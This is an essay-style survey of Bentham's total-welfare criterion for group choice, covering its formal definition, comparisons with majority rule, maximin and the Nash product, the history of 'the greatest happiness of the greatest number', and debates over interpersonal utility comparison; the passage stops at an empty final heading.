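# Bentham's total-welfare criterion as a rule for aggregating group judgements: origins, standing and limits

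## What it means to choose by total welfare

The total-welfare criterion is a rule for choosing on behalf of a group. It scores each option by adding up how well every member of the group would do under it, and ranks the options by that score. Economists often call it the utilitarian or Benthamite criterion, after Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher and legal reformer who judged laws by the happiness they brought to the whole community. Utilitarianism as a moral theory is broader, since it also covers how individuals should act. The criterion is the part of it that a committee, a parliament or an economist assessing a tax can use to judge which option is best for the group as a whole, given what each option does for each person.

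A group needs a rule for choosing when its members disagree. If everyone in a village wants a clinic more than a road, the village can build the clinic. Usually some want the clinic and others the road, a few care a great deal while most care a little, and the money covers only one. Social choice theory studies such problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as the study of how individual inputs, such as votes, preferences, judgements or welfare, combine into a collective output. A ballot shows which option a voter favours but not how much she stands to gain from it, and the total-welfare criterion needs that information.

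### Utility and the rules that combine it

Utility is a number that represents how good an option is for one person. If Ann has a utility of 8 under one policy and 6 under another, she is better off under the first. The number does not specify what makes her better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that the same formal framework can compare people's resources, opportunities or capabilities as well as their satisfaction.

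The criterion adds up people's utilities, not their incomes, and confusing the two makes it look cruder than it is. Economists usually assume that an extra pound adds less utility for someone who already has many. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's utility is the square root of her income. If one person has 100 pounds and another has nothing, their total utility is 10. If each has 50, it is about 14.1, so the criterion favours the equal split. But that preference comes entirely from the shape of the utility function. The criterion gives no weight to inequality in the utilities themselves, so it ranks utilities of 7 and 7 equally with utilities of 14 and 0.

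A social welfare function is any rule that turns a list of individual utilities into one ranking of options for the group. Economists write its general form as W(u1, u2, ..., un), where u1 is the first person's utility under the option in question, u2 the second person's, and so on, and they name it after Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in the 1930s and 1940s. (The terminology is untidy. Kenneth Arrow used the same phrase for rules that start from people's rankings alone, without any numbers, and rules that take numbers as their input often go by the name "social welfare functionals".) The total-welfare criterion is the simplest member of the family:

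W = u1 + u2 + ... + un

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, call the option with the largest W the "Bentham solution", and allow for several if there is a tie. Each person's utility is counted once and with equal weight, so the total stays the same if two people trade places. Only utility counts, so promises, rights and what people deserve can affect the result only by making someone better or worse off. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called this restriction "welfarism" and thought it severe. It is nonetheless close to standard practice in economics. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, observes that economists studying public policy have mostly used social welfare functions that depend on personal welfare alone, and have commonly presumed that each person's welfare should be added together.

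Three rivals to the sum come up constantly in this literature. The most familiar is majority rule, which takes the options two at a time. Option x beats option y if

(number of people with ui(x) > ui(y)) > (number of people with ui(y) > ui(x))

Here ui(x) is person i's utility under x. Only the direction of each person's preference counts, so someone whose life depends on the choice has one vote, the same as a neighbour who barely minds.

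Maximin goes to the other extreme and looks at a single person, whoever is worst off under each option:

W = min(u1, u2, ..., un)

The group then takes the option whose worst-off member does best. People usually link this rule with the American philosopher John Rawls and his *A Theory of Justice* (1971). But Rawls applied his principle to what he called primary goods (income, liberties, opportunities and other things that anyone would want whatever their plans) rather than utility.

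The Nash product multiplies where Bentham's rule adds. It comes from the mathematician John Nash, who in 1950 was working on bargaining between two parties, and it measures each person's utility from a fallback point, the outcome they are left with if talks fail. With di for person i's utility at that point, the rule for n people is

W = (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2) × ... × (un − dn)

If everyone's fallback is zero, this is the product of the utilities. The formula applies only to agreements that leave nobody below their fallback, because two negative gains would otherwise multiply into a positive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the rule somewhere between the sum and maximin in spirit.

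### Five people and four policies

In this example, five people have to adopt one of four policies, and the table gives each person's utility under each policy.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 41 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 38 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| D | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |

The total-welfare criterion picks A, with 41, and the fifth person then has 1. The criterion has not overlooked her. Her 1 went into the total on the same terms as the four 10s, and the total still came out highest. (Each of the other three rules picks a different policy from this table.)

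The table is based on the assumption that one unit of utility for the first person is worth as much as one unit for the fifth. Without that assumption the last column would be meaningless, and economists have argued for about a century over whether it is justified to make it.

### Total and average

Some writers state the criterion in terms of average welfare instead of total welfare. For the five people above, the averages are 8.2, 7.6, 7.0 and 6.6, which put the options in the same order as the totals. The two versions always give the same order when the group has the same number of members under every option, because dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

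The two versions can rank options differently when the choice affects how many people there are. A population of 10 people at utility 8 has a total of 80, while a population of 100 people at utility 1 has a total of 100. The sum therefore ranks the larger, much worse-off population higher, while the average ranks the smaller one higher, by 8 to 1. With large enough numbers, the sum ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a small and flourishing one, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average also has awkward consequences. It makes adding a person whose life is good but a little below the current average count as a loss, and it ranks a happier population above a less happy one however tiny the happier one is.

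Critical-level utilitarianism is one attempt to avoid this problem. It subtracts a fixed amount c from each person's utility before adding, so that only lives above c raise the score. With c set at 2, the small population in the example scores 10 × (8 − 2) = 60 and the large one 100 × (1 − 2) = −100. If the group's size is fixed, subtracting c from everyone's utility lowers all the totals equally and does not change the ranking. A committee or an electorate choosing among policies for its existing members can therefore use the total, average or critical-level version and get the same answer.

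### Happiness, preference and agreement

So far the numbers in the table have had no stated meaning. Writers who use the word "Benthamite" have used such numbers to represent at least three different things, and which one they mean is not clear from the word alone.

In the oldest reading, welfare means happiness. Classical utilitarians held that pleasure was good in itself and pain bad in itself, so adding utilities meant adding up pleasure net of pain. *On the notion of measurable utility* (2023), a mathematical study with a historical introduction, describes this outlook as a "calculated hedonism", in which a good utilitarian would need a kind of moral arithmetic to work out what to do.

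Modern economists more often use "welfare" to mean satisfied preferences. The utilities in Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos's Bentham solution are of this sort. In their example, two researchers, Jeremy and John, are deciding whether to work in a laboratory or a café, and the utilities measure how strongly each man favours each place in sun and in rain. These utilities are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps between them matter as well as their order. But a strong preference need not be a preference for one's own pleasure. A woman may want above all that her grandchildren keep the family farm after her death, though she will not be alive to enjoy it. Manski makes this point against Sen, who wrote as if utilitarianism assumed that people pursue happiness. Manski replies that the economist's concept of utility "places no restrictions on what individuals seek to maximize", and that people may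 well care about justice or about how others live. He seems right about the concept, but Sen's description still fits a good deal of applied work, which Manski concedes has often assumed self-centred individuals.

The third reading is much more recent, and it is a bigger departure than the move from happiness to preference. Here the numbers measure agreement: how close the group's judgement comes to each member's own. A judgement in this sense is a rating or comparison that a person states, for instance that environmental protection matters more than economic growth, or that a certain action respects a certain value. González-Pachón and Romero (2016), in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, derived principles under those three names as special cases of one mathematical task, which is to minimise a distance. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value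 Alignment*, used a distance of this type to decide which values an AI system should follow when the people it serves hold different ones. In the version that they call utilitarian, or the "Benthamite solution", the group adopts the judgement that minimises

w1 × |r1 − r| + w2 × |r2 − r| + ... + wn × |rn − r|

where r1 is the first member's rating, r is the group's rating, and w1 is the weight that the first member's view carries. With several ratings to settle, the same sum runs over all of them.

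*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows what the criterion adds up. Four friends are deciding how to travel, and they rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Suppose they need a single rating and all four count equally. A group rating of 3 leaves disagreements of 4, 0, 0 and 2, a total of 6. Any other rating leaves a larger total (2 and 4 each leave 8), so the Benthamite answer is 3.

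"Utility" has no single definition even within this reading. In their own method, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues square the distance instead of using it directly. They first scale it up for values that the person cares about more, then put a minus sign in front of the square, so that perfect agreement has a utility of 0 and any disagreement has a negative utility. The second and third friends both rated the car at 3, but the second gives safety a weight of 0.6 and the third only 0.3. Moving the group's rating one point away from 3 therefore lowers the second friend's utility by 6.25 and the third's by about 2. If all four friends had to share one rating, the sum of these utilities would be largest at about 3.05 instead of 3. The difference is small here, but it comes entirely from the choice of how to measure disagreement.

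Lera-Leri and colleagues write that their Benthamite solution "maximises the total welfare". That is true only if welfare means having the group share one's opinion. The friend who rated the car at 7 would have the highest possible utility if the group also settled on 7, even if he were later injured in a crash in that car. The encyclopedia's survey of social choice treats welfare aggregation and judgement aggregation in separate parts, although the judgements it covers are mostly verdicts of true or false on connected propositions, such as those a court has to reach.

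The fifth person's 1 under policy A therefore describes three different situations, depending on what the numbers measure. If they measure happiness, her life under A is close to miserable. If they measure satisfied preferences, she gets almost nothing she wanted, though she may still be cheerful. If they measure agreement, the group has adopted a policy she thinks is badly wrong, though she may be comfortable under it. The sum is 41 in each case, but a reason for accepting her 1 as a measure of agreement may not be a reason for accepting it as a measure of happiness.

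## How Bentham arrived at the sum and dropped "the greatest number"

Bentham is known for the phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", but he did not invent it. He left it out of his main book on the subject, and three years before his death he gave a reason for dropping "the greatest number". The phrase combines two aims, a large amount of happiness and a large number of happy people, and a group can often have more of one only by accepting less of the other. Bentham took about fifty years to separate the two in print or in manuscript, and he never did so completely.

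### The source of the phrase

Versions of the phrase circulated before Bentham was born. Gustafsson (2018), in *Bentham's Binary Form of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, traces it to the German philosopher Leibniz, who wrote in 1700 of obtaining the most good for the greatest possible multitude. The Scottish moral philosopher Francis Hutcheson came closer in the 1720s with "that Action is best, which procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest numbers", as quoted in *Joseph Priestley*, an online profile of the English chemist and political writer. According to Merz (1906), the Victorian historian Leslie Stephen thought Hutcheson was the first to proclaim the formula. But Bentham did not know Hutcheson's version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015).

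In *Deontology, or the Science of Morality*, Bentham recalled that Priestley had printed the phrase in italics in a 1768 essay on government, but Bentham was mistaken. The closest sentence in the essay makes "the good and happiness of the members, that is the majority of the members" the standard for everything a state does. Bentham had been less sure in the 1780s, when he credited Priestley "unless it was Beccaria".

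Robert Shackleton resolved the question in 1972 when he found the exact English words in an anonymous translation of *On Crimes and Punishments*, the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria's 1764 treatise on criminal law. Burns, in *Happiness and Utility* (2005), dates the translation to 1768 and thinks Bentham probably read it in 1769. Schofield, in *«The first steps rightly directed in the track of legislation»* (2019), dates it to 1767. Burns and Schofield both accept the case, which rests on the match of wording and dates and on Bentham's well-documented admiration for Beccaria.

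Schofield adds that the translator had changed the meaning. Beccaria's Italian, *la massima felicità divisa nel maggior numero*, means the greatest happiness *shared among* the greatest number. Schofield suspects that the translator could not see how a "greatest happiness" could be shared, since the expression mixes adding happiness up with distributing it. So the phrase Bentham picked up no longer explicitly mentioned sharing. He called it a "fundamental axiom" and the measure of right and wrong in his first substantial publication, *A Fragment on Government* (1776), an anonymous attack on the jurist William Blackstone.

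Bentham also owed Beccaria a way of valuing pleasures, which was more useful than a phrase. In a manuscript of the 1770s he wrote that the French philosopher Helvétius had taught him to see happiness as made up of individual pleasures, and that Beccaria had supplied the features by which to estimate the value of each one. Bentham gathered these features from Beccaria's scattered remarks about what makes a punishment effective, for example that a lasting pain impresses the mind more than an intense one. He reasoned that punishment is only pain applied for a purpose, so whatever makes a punishment weigh more makes any other pain weigh more, and the same should go for pleasures.

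### Adding up pleasures and pains

Bentham set out the result in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he had printed in 1780 but did not publish until 1789. His argument starts from the view that "the community" is the name of a fictitious entity, and that the term means something only when we can translate it into statements about real things, in this case particular people and what they feel. The interest of the community is then the sum of the interests of its members. He thought it "vain to talk of the interest of the community" before understanding the interest of an individual.

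This rules out the claim that a nation's glory could outweigh the suffering of everyone in it. It gives less support for adding up welfare, because someone could agree that a community is nothing more than its members and still judge it by how its worst-off member fares. Bentham gave no argument for moving from considering only the members to summing their welfare.

In chapter IV he explained how to carry out the addition, a procedure that later writers named the felicific calculus. The value of a single pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how near it is in time. Gustafsson suggests, on the basis of a discussion that Bentham published much later, that he meant these to be multiplied:

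value = intensity × duration × probability × e^(−rt)

Here t is the number of years until the pleasure or pain arrives, and r is the rate at which its value shrinks with delay. A pleasure of intensity 10 that lasts two hours has a value of 20 if it is certain and immediate. If it has an even chance of happening and is ten years away, its value at a rate of 5 per cent is 10 × 2 × 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 6.1. Bentham used 5 per cent in his own illustration, but he never said what the right rate was.

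With a way to value each feeling, the procedure for judging an act runs as follows.

1. Start with one of the people whom the act most directly affects. Value each pleasure and each pain that it seems to produce for her at first.
2. Value the pleasures and pains that follow later. (Bentham called a pleasure "fecund" if it was likely to bring more pleasures after it, and "pure" if it was unlikely to bring pains.)
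3. Add up her pleasures, add up her pains, and take the difference. This is the act's good or bad tendency for her.
4. Do the same for every other person whose interests the act touches.
5. Add together the good tendencies for everyone who gains, then the bad tendencies for everyone who loses. The balance is the act's tendency for the community.

The five people and four policies of the earlier table can serve as a test, if we take the utilities to measure happiness. Suppose the group has policy D, which gives its members 11, 11, 11, 0 and 0, and is thinking of moving to policy A, which gives them 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1. The first three people lose 1 each, so the bad tendencies come to 3. The fourth gains 10 and the fifth gains 1, so the good tendencies come to 11. The balance is 8 in favour of moving, which is also the difference between the two totals, 41 and 33. This is no accident. For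 any two options x and y,

[u1(x) − u1(y)] + [u2(x) − u2(y)] + ... + [un(x) − un(y)] = W(x) − W(y)

Adding up everyone's gains and losses therefore ranks two options the same way as the total-welfare criterion, even though Bentham's steps don't include calculating the community's total happiness. The number of people matters only at step 4, where it determines how many balances to add. Pleasing many people adds nothing to an act's value beyond the pleasure each of them gets from it.

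Bentham offered these steps as a model and did not expect anyone to work through them before every decision. He thought a deliberation was more exact the closer it came to the model. For most purposes, a legislator could rely on what experience had shown about the general tendency of a type of act.

### The missing phrase

The phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" does not appear anywhere in this long book. Shackleton believed that it was absent from everything Bentham published for more than forty years after 1776. Bentham used it again in 1820, and constantly from then until his death.

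Bentham himself explained only part of this. In a footnote to the second edition of the *Introduction*, in 1823, he regretted having called his doctrine the "principle of utility", because the word did not bring pleasure and pain to mind as clearly as "happiness" did. Elsewhere he said he had chosen it out of custom, since Hume and Helvétius had used it. That explains why he used "utility", but as Burns points out, nothing would have prevented him from using the old phrase alongside it.

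The philosopher David Lyons proposed in 1973 that Bentham avoided the phrase because he did not then believe what it implied. On Lyons's reading, the *Introduction* tells people to promote the interests of those they direct. A private person directs only himself, so his standard is his own happiness, while a government directs everyone in the country, so its standard is the happiness of the whole community. A slogan about the greatest number would misdescribe both standards, since it suggests concern for everyone an act affects. Lyons thought Bentham could hold this double standard because he assumed that the interests of people in one community naturally harmonise.

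Burns finds this hard to reconcile with the text. In the book's last chapter Bentham wrote that a private man should always aim at his own happiness "and of that of his fellow-creatures". Bentham did keep referring to "the community", but he was writing for legislators, who deal with a community, and when he turned to international law he made "the common and equal utility of all nations" the standard. He also did not later reserve the phrase for humanity as a whole, since in 1823 he applied it expressly to the members of one state. Burns seems to have the stronger argument. In the same last chapter, Bentham also defines ethics as the art of directing conduct towards the "greatest possible quantity of happiness" for those concerned, which states the sum without mentioning the greatest number.

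Bentham was using the phrase again in manuscripts by 1811 at the latest, which is too early for Shackleton's explanation of its return. Shackleton thought that James Mill, Bentham's collaborator and the father of John Stuart Mill, came across the phrase in the half-forgotten *Fragment* and reminded Bentham of it by using it in an 1820 encyclopaedia article on government. Burns allows that Mill might have prompted Bentham earlier, as the two were already working closely together, but finds no evidence that he did.

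Burns keeps Shackleton's link between the phrase and politics. Around 1808 or 1809 Bentham began to turn into a radical democrat, and he came to see almost every existing government as a few rulers serving themselves at the expense of their many subjects. Accusing rulers of preferring their own happiness to that of the greatest number made a usable slogan, whereas accusing them of violating the principle of utility would have stirred nobody. This explains the phrase's return better than its disappearance, but the disappearance may need little explaining, since a slogan would have served no purpose in a technical introduction to a penal code.

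### The argument of 1829

The phrase "the greatest number" works well enough against a ruling few, because it leaves out only a handful of magistrates. It works less well when the majority does the harm. In August 1822 Bentham tried to state exactly when his principle needed the phrase. He wrote that the proper end of government is the greatest happiness "of all". Where one person's happiness competes with another's, and only as far as it does, the end becomes the greatest happiness of the greatest number. If one person's happiness could grow without limit and never reduce another's, "of all" would be enough. He thought the longer formula was necessary because anyone's happiness may at any time compete with anyone else's.

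"The greatest happiness of the greatest number" does not settle which policy to choose when one benefits more people and the other produces more total happiness. Policies A and D are such a case: three people do better under D, by 1 each, and two do better under A, by 10 and by 1. The answer is D if the phrase means giving the larger group the most happiness it can have, and A if it means the largest total.

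In an essay written in the summer of 1829 for the *Westminster Review*, a radical journal he had helped to fund, Bentham announced that he had incontestable grounds in reason for "discarding this appendage", the words "the greatest number". He argued that if a community is divided into a majority and a minority, and the minority's feelings are left out of the account, the result for the community's stock of happiness will be "loss, not profit". The more nearly equal the two groups are, the plainer this will be. His examples of minorities were the Catholics of Great Britain and the Protestants of Ireland. He seems to have thought that the "greatest number" principle would allow the majority in either country to enslave the minority. In another essay, which Gustafsson quotes, he imagined two communities of 1,001 and 1,000 people. The rulers could keep the larger in the greatest comfort and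 the smaller in the greatest possible torment, and still conform to the slogan.

A little algebra shows how far this argument reaches. Suppose that M people in the majority each gain g from some measure, and m people in the minority each lose l. The total changes by

M × g − m × l

A group that ignores the minority will adopt the measure whenever g is above zero. But total welfare falls whenever l ÷ g is greater than M ÷ m. With 1,001 people against 1,000, each loss need only be slightly larger than each gain for this to happen. With 900 against 100, each loss has to be more than nine times as large as each gain.

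Bentham wrote as if the loss to the community always followed, but it does not. He held that losing a thing usually hurts one person more than gaining it pleases another, which supports his conclusion when the two groups are close in size. When the minority is small, each member's loss must be much larger than each majority member's gain for the conclusion to hold. This is a problem because small minorities are often the ones that most need protection.

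As an argument against counting heads, it succeeds. Three people out of five prefer D to A, and a group that consulted only those three would choose D and throw away 8 units of happiness. Now compare A with policy B, under which the five people have 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6. Moving from B to A gives four people 2 more each and takes 5 from the fifth. Nobody has left her feelings out of the account. Her loss is two and a half times as large as each of the others' gains, but there are four of them, and the total rises by 3. Nothing in the 1829 argument tells against this move, since the whole complaint against "the greatest number" was that it could lower the total. (Bentham had other resources for her, in particular a principle that gave great weight to security, but that is a separate part of his theory.)

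He seems to have accepted the consequence. In a declaration of principles that he drafted for parliamentary candidates in 1831, he said that government should provide everyone with an equal quantity of happiness unless this was impossible, which it would be when government had to sacrifice "a portion of the happiness of a few" to the greater happiness of the rest. That describes the move from B to A quite well. The same passage also uses "the greatest happiness of the greatest number", two years after he had called for the phrase's removal. The phrase also appears in the volume of his *Constitutional Code* published in 1830, but the printers had finished that volume in 1827.

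### Whether Bentham wanted the largest total

Scholars disagree about the 1831 passage and about whether Bentham was aiming at the largest possible sum. The philosopher Gerald Postema takes the passage to mean that government should aim at an equal distribution, and should turn to the greatest happiness only when equality is out of reach. Gustafsson takes it to mean that government should aim at the greatest happiness, even where this requires an unequal distribution. Gustafsson's reading fits the end of Bentham's sentence better, because equality is "impossible" there in the sense that it would take more happiness from the rest than it would save for the few.

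A different doubt comes from the *Introduction*, where Bentham wrote that an act conforms to the principle of utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness is greater than its tendency to diminish it. Several philosophers, including Anthony Quinton and Marcus Singer, took this to mean that an act is right as long as it produces more pleasure than pain, whatever else the agent could have done. That would make Bentham a "satisficer", someone content with a good enough result. An act that brings 2 units of pleasure and 1 of pain would pass, even if refraining would have brought 3 units of pleasure and no pain.

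Gustafsson replies that this reading turns Bentham's views on punishment into nonsense. Bentham held that all punishment is in itself an evil, and that a legislator should allow it only where it promises to exclude some greater evil. Such a punishment may produce more pain than pleasure, so the satisficing reading would make it wrong. Bentham's view makes sense only if we compare the outcomes with and without the punishment. Gustafsson shows that Bentham repeatedly treated averting a pain as "the same thing" as producing a pleasure. If we read chapter IV that way, its columns of pleasures and pains include those the act prevents, and the final balance is the difference the act makes.

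On this interpretation Bentham compared each act only with not doing it. Gustafsson argues that this comparison still leads to the maximum. Suppose our group adopts B (total 38) and would otherwise have adopted C (total 35). Adopting B was right, since it added 3. But the group also refrained from adopting A, which was wrong because it left the group 3 units worse off. The group can avoid doing anything wrong only by choosing A. When two options tie for the best, the argument also needs complex acts made up of several refusals, which Bentham never spelled out. He rarely discussed choices among more than two options. But the main conclusion does not depend on Gustafsson's argument, because Bentham stated the maximising aim outright in several places. He wrote, for example, that misrule occurs whenever rulers fail to produce happiness that a different line of conduct would have produced.

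Gustafsson also thinks that Bentham meant total rather than average happiness. Bentham once argued that it was better to make 10,000 existing people richer than to add very poor people to the population. An average utilitarian would object that the newcomers lower the average, but Bentham's reason was that a single accident can kill people living at bare subsistence, while a community with some surplus wealth can keep them alive.

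Baujard (2010), in *Collective interest vs. individual interest in Bentham's Felicific Calculus*, is more guarded about the sum. She has no doubt that Bentham was a welfarist in Sen's sense, but says that his use of the sum as the criterion "may be controversial". She argues that "only individual utilities count" can mean either that individual utilities are the information from which we calculate social welfare, or that social welfare is at its highest if and only if individual utilities are. These two meanings differ when interests conflict, because what is best for the group is then not best for each member, and Baujard concludes that a consistent follower of Bentham should put fairness before the total. Her conclusion concerns what Bentham's principles commit him to. Gustafsson's account has more textual support as a description of what Bentham told legislators to calculate.

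### "Everybody to count for one"

Those who find a concern for fairness in Bentham often cite another famous line, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". This wording comes from John Stuart Mill, who called it "Bentham's dictum" in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Postema located the nearest wording in Bentham's own works, which Mill evidently reworded more neatly, in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827): "every individual in the country tells for one; no individual for more than one".

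Majority rule and the sum both satisfy the dictum, although it sounds like a rule for voting. In our group, majority rule gives each person one vote, and the sum counts a unit of the fifth person's happiness exactly as much as a unit of the first person's. The two procedures give opposite answers when comparing A with D, so the dictum cannot decide between them. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* (2008), calls it a principle of equal consideration of interests, which is a fair description of what it meant in Bentham's system. In the formula for W, it means giving every person's utility a weight of 1.

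The theologian and philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought that Bentham had added the dictum as a rule of distribution, because the greatest-happiness principle cannot choose between arrangements with the same total. His example, from 1907, was a community of a hundred people in which we could make everyone equally happy, or make twenty-five people four times as happy and leave the rest with nothing. *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) rejects this reading and sides with the scholar Amnon Goldworth, who held that Bentham cared about how happiness was distributed only because the distribution affects the total. Goldworth's view fits the procedure in chapter IV, which has no step for checking who ends up with what.

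### Sidgwick and Edgeworth

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already raised Rashdall's worry about ties in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the most careful Victorian statement of the doctrine. Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with each pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. He saw that several distributions might produce the same surplus, and proposed to choose among them by "pure equality", for which he cited Bentham's formula. Equality could break ties between equal totals but never override a larger one. Where the size of the population could change, he thought it should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls.

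Francis Ysidro Edgeworth, an Irish economist who admired Sidgwick, turned this into mathematics. In an 1877 monograph, which Yee (2023) considers unduly neglected in *Edgeworth's Mathematization of Social Well-Being*, he had already applied to ethics the calculus of variations, a technique for finding the best shape of a whole curve instead of the best single number. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), he set the utilitarian the task of finding the distribution of means and labour, and the quality and number of the population, that yield the greatest possible happiness. He defined that happiness as an integral, the continuous version of a sum, which combines the number of people enjoying themselves at each moment with the degree of their enjoyment and adds the results over time. When he reprinted the essay in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he described the aim as the greatest sum of pleasure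 over all time and all sentient beings.

In the same book he complained that "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" requires people to maximise two things at once. In the table, no policy maximises both if being happy means having at least 7, because policy A has the most happiness but makes only four people happy, while policy C makes all five happy. Gustafsson defends the slogan by reading "the greatest number" as an instruction to include as many people as possible, meaning everybody, when adding up the happiness. That reading removes the contradiction and fits what Leibniz had written. But the slogan is also easily read the other way, as Bentham himself complained in 1829.

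Edgeworth's version made it plain that if some people get more pleasure than others from the same means, the largest total requires giving them more. Edgeworth accepted this. Everybody still counts for one, in that a unit of pleasure has the same weight whoever feels it, but the shares can be very unequal. Later economists were less willing to accept such conclusions. Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, argues that from Joseph Schumpeter onwards they removed the utilitarianism from his work and kept the tools. The integral also assumes that one person's pleasure can be added to another's. Bentham had called that assumption a "fictitious postulatum", as Binmore (2011) recalls in *Jeremy Bentham*, but still relied on it.

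## What must be measurable before welfare can be added

Adding people's pleasures together takes less information than it seems to, but that information is hard to get. In the table of five people and four policies, if the fifth person's utilities all rise by 100, to 101, 106, 107 and 100, the totals become 141, 138, 135 and 133, so A still comes first by the same margins. If her original utilities double instead, to 2, 12, 14 and 0, the totals become 42 for A, 44 for B, 42 for C and 33 for D, and the criterion picks B.

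The doubling changes how much one unit on her scale counts relative to one unit on somebody else's, but not how she lives under any policy. If one of her units is worth k of anyone else's, the four totals are 40 + k, 32 + 6k, 28 + 7k and 33. A has the highest total when k is below 1.6, B when k is between 1.6 and 4, and C when k is above 4. The group has to know which of these ranges k falls in, but it doesn't need the exact value.

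### Gaps between utilities

The sum depends only on differences between utilities. Replace each person's ui with

ai + b × ui

where b is positive and the same for everyone, while ai may differ from person to person. The ai cancel when we compare two options, and every gap between two totals changes by the same factor b, so the ranking stays as it was. If b can differ between people as well, the ranking can change, as it did when we doubled one column.

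Economists call this requirement cardinal unit comparability. It means that gains and losses can be compared in size across people, so that the fifth person's gain from moving from A to B (5 units) can be said to be two and a half times the first person's loss (2 units). It does not require comparing their levels of welfare, such as whether the fifth person is worse off than the first, which maximin does require.

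The gaps within one person's scale are easier to measure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to find them from the risks a person will take. In Binmore's account, we assign 100 to a very good outcome and 0 to a very bad one, then offer the person lottery tickets with those two outcomes as the only prizes. If the person is willing to swap a third outcome for a ticket once the chance of the good prize reaches 75 per cent, that outcome has a utility of 75. The choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

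The difficulty is that the scale is arbitrary. The fifth person likes C best and D least. On her original numbers, she should be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 6/7 chance of C and a 1/7 chance of D, because 6/7 × 7 = 6. On the doubled numbers she should still be indifferent, because 6/7 × 14 = 12. So we could not learn which column is right from any choice she makes for herself. Binmore compares this to judging which of two rooms is warmer without knowing whether their thermometers use the same kind of degrees.

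### Apples and pears

Bentham saw part of this problem. In a manuscript that Binmore quotes, he wrote that one man's happiness will never be another man's, so that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". He still added happiness across people because he thought political reasoning could not proceed otherwise.

Bentham was more specific in his papers on civil law, in a passage that Quinn (2013) reproduces in the original French in *Bentham on Mensuration*. He sets aside each individual's peculiar sensibility, which he calls inscrutable, and all of the individual's circumstances except wealth, because otherwise, he says, nobody could form any general proposition. This is a reasonable policy for a legislator whose law affects a million people, since individual quirks will tend to cancel out if they are unrelated to who gains and who loses. It works less well for a group of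 five. It also fails for a large population when the quirks correlate with the losses, for instance when a measure falls mainly on people whom illness has made unusually vulnerable.

Bentham took account of differences in sensibility where they were visible. *The Rationale of Punishment*, which an editor compiled from his manuscripts, warns that the same nominal punishment is not the same real punishment for everyone. Taking pen and ink away from a professional author deprives him of both his amusement and his living, while most prisoners would hardly notice the loss.

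### Robbins's objection and the replies

The best-known attack on such comparisons came from Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics. In a 1938 article he told a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's system to a Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins himself sympathized with equality, but he did not think any observation could prove the Brahmin wrong. He thought the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction was an ethical principle that economists had been passing off as science. In the table, if the fifth person were the Brahmin and we believed him, k would be 10 and the group would have to choose C.

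One reply is that people compare each other's welfare all the time. John Harsanyi, an economist who defended adding welfare across people, gave the example of someone with a spare opera ticket deciding which of two friends would enjoy it more. Binmore adds that a society's standards of comparison have evolved along with its habits of fairness, so we can discover them by observation. But observation shows only which standard people use, not whether it is correct. The Brahmin was also applying his society's standard, and Robbins could accept Binmore's account without changing his mind.

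A better reply is that, without comparisons, a group can say little more than that one option is better than another when somebody gains and nobody loses (economists call this a Pareto improvement). That test cannot rank any pair of policies in our table, since every move from one to another makes someone worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, make a similar point about Arrow's framework for social choice. Because the framework starts from rankings alone, it cannot express the utilitarian case for more equal incomes.

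The approach d'Aspremont and Gevers survey, which began with Sen, starts with the comparison between people. An "ethical observer" first chooses utility functions for everyone that she regards as comparable, then applies a rule such as the sum. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that thoroughly rational observers can disagree completely about the first step, and that the theory can do little to settle their disagreement. They thereby concede most of what Robbins said about where the comparisons come from, but not the claim, which Binmore says some economics students still learn, that the comparisons are meaningless.

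The comparisons also need not be exact. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, assumes that we can only sometimes say whether one person's gain is greater than another's. Such partial comparisons may be enough to choose between the options. If the group knows only that the fifth person's unit is worth between half and one and a half times anyone else's, A still has the largest total. A also beats D when we are unsure about all five people, provided that nobody's unit is worth more than three and a half times anybody else's. I think almost any practical committee could agree on that limit for its own members.

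### Just-noticeable differences

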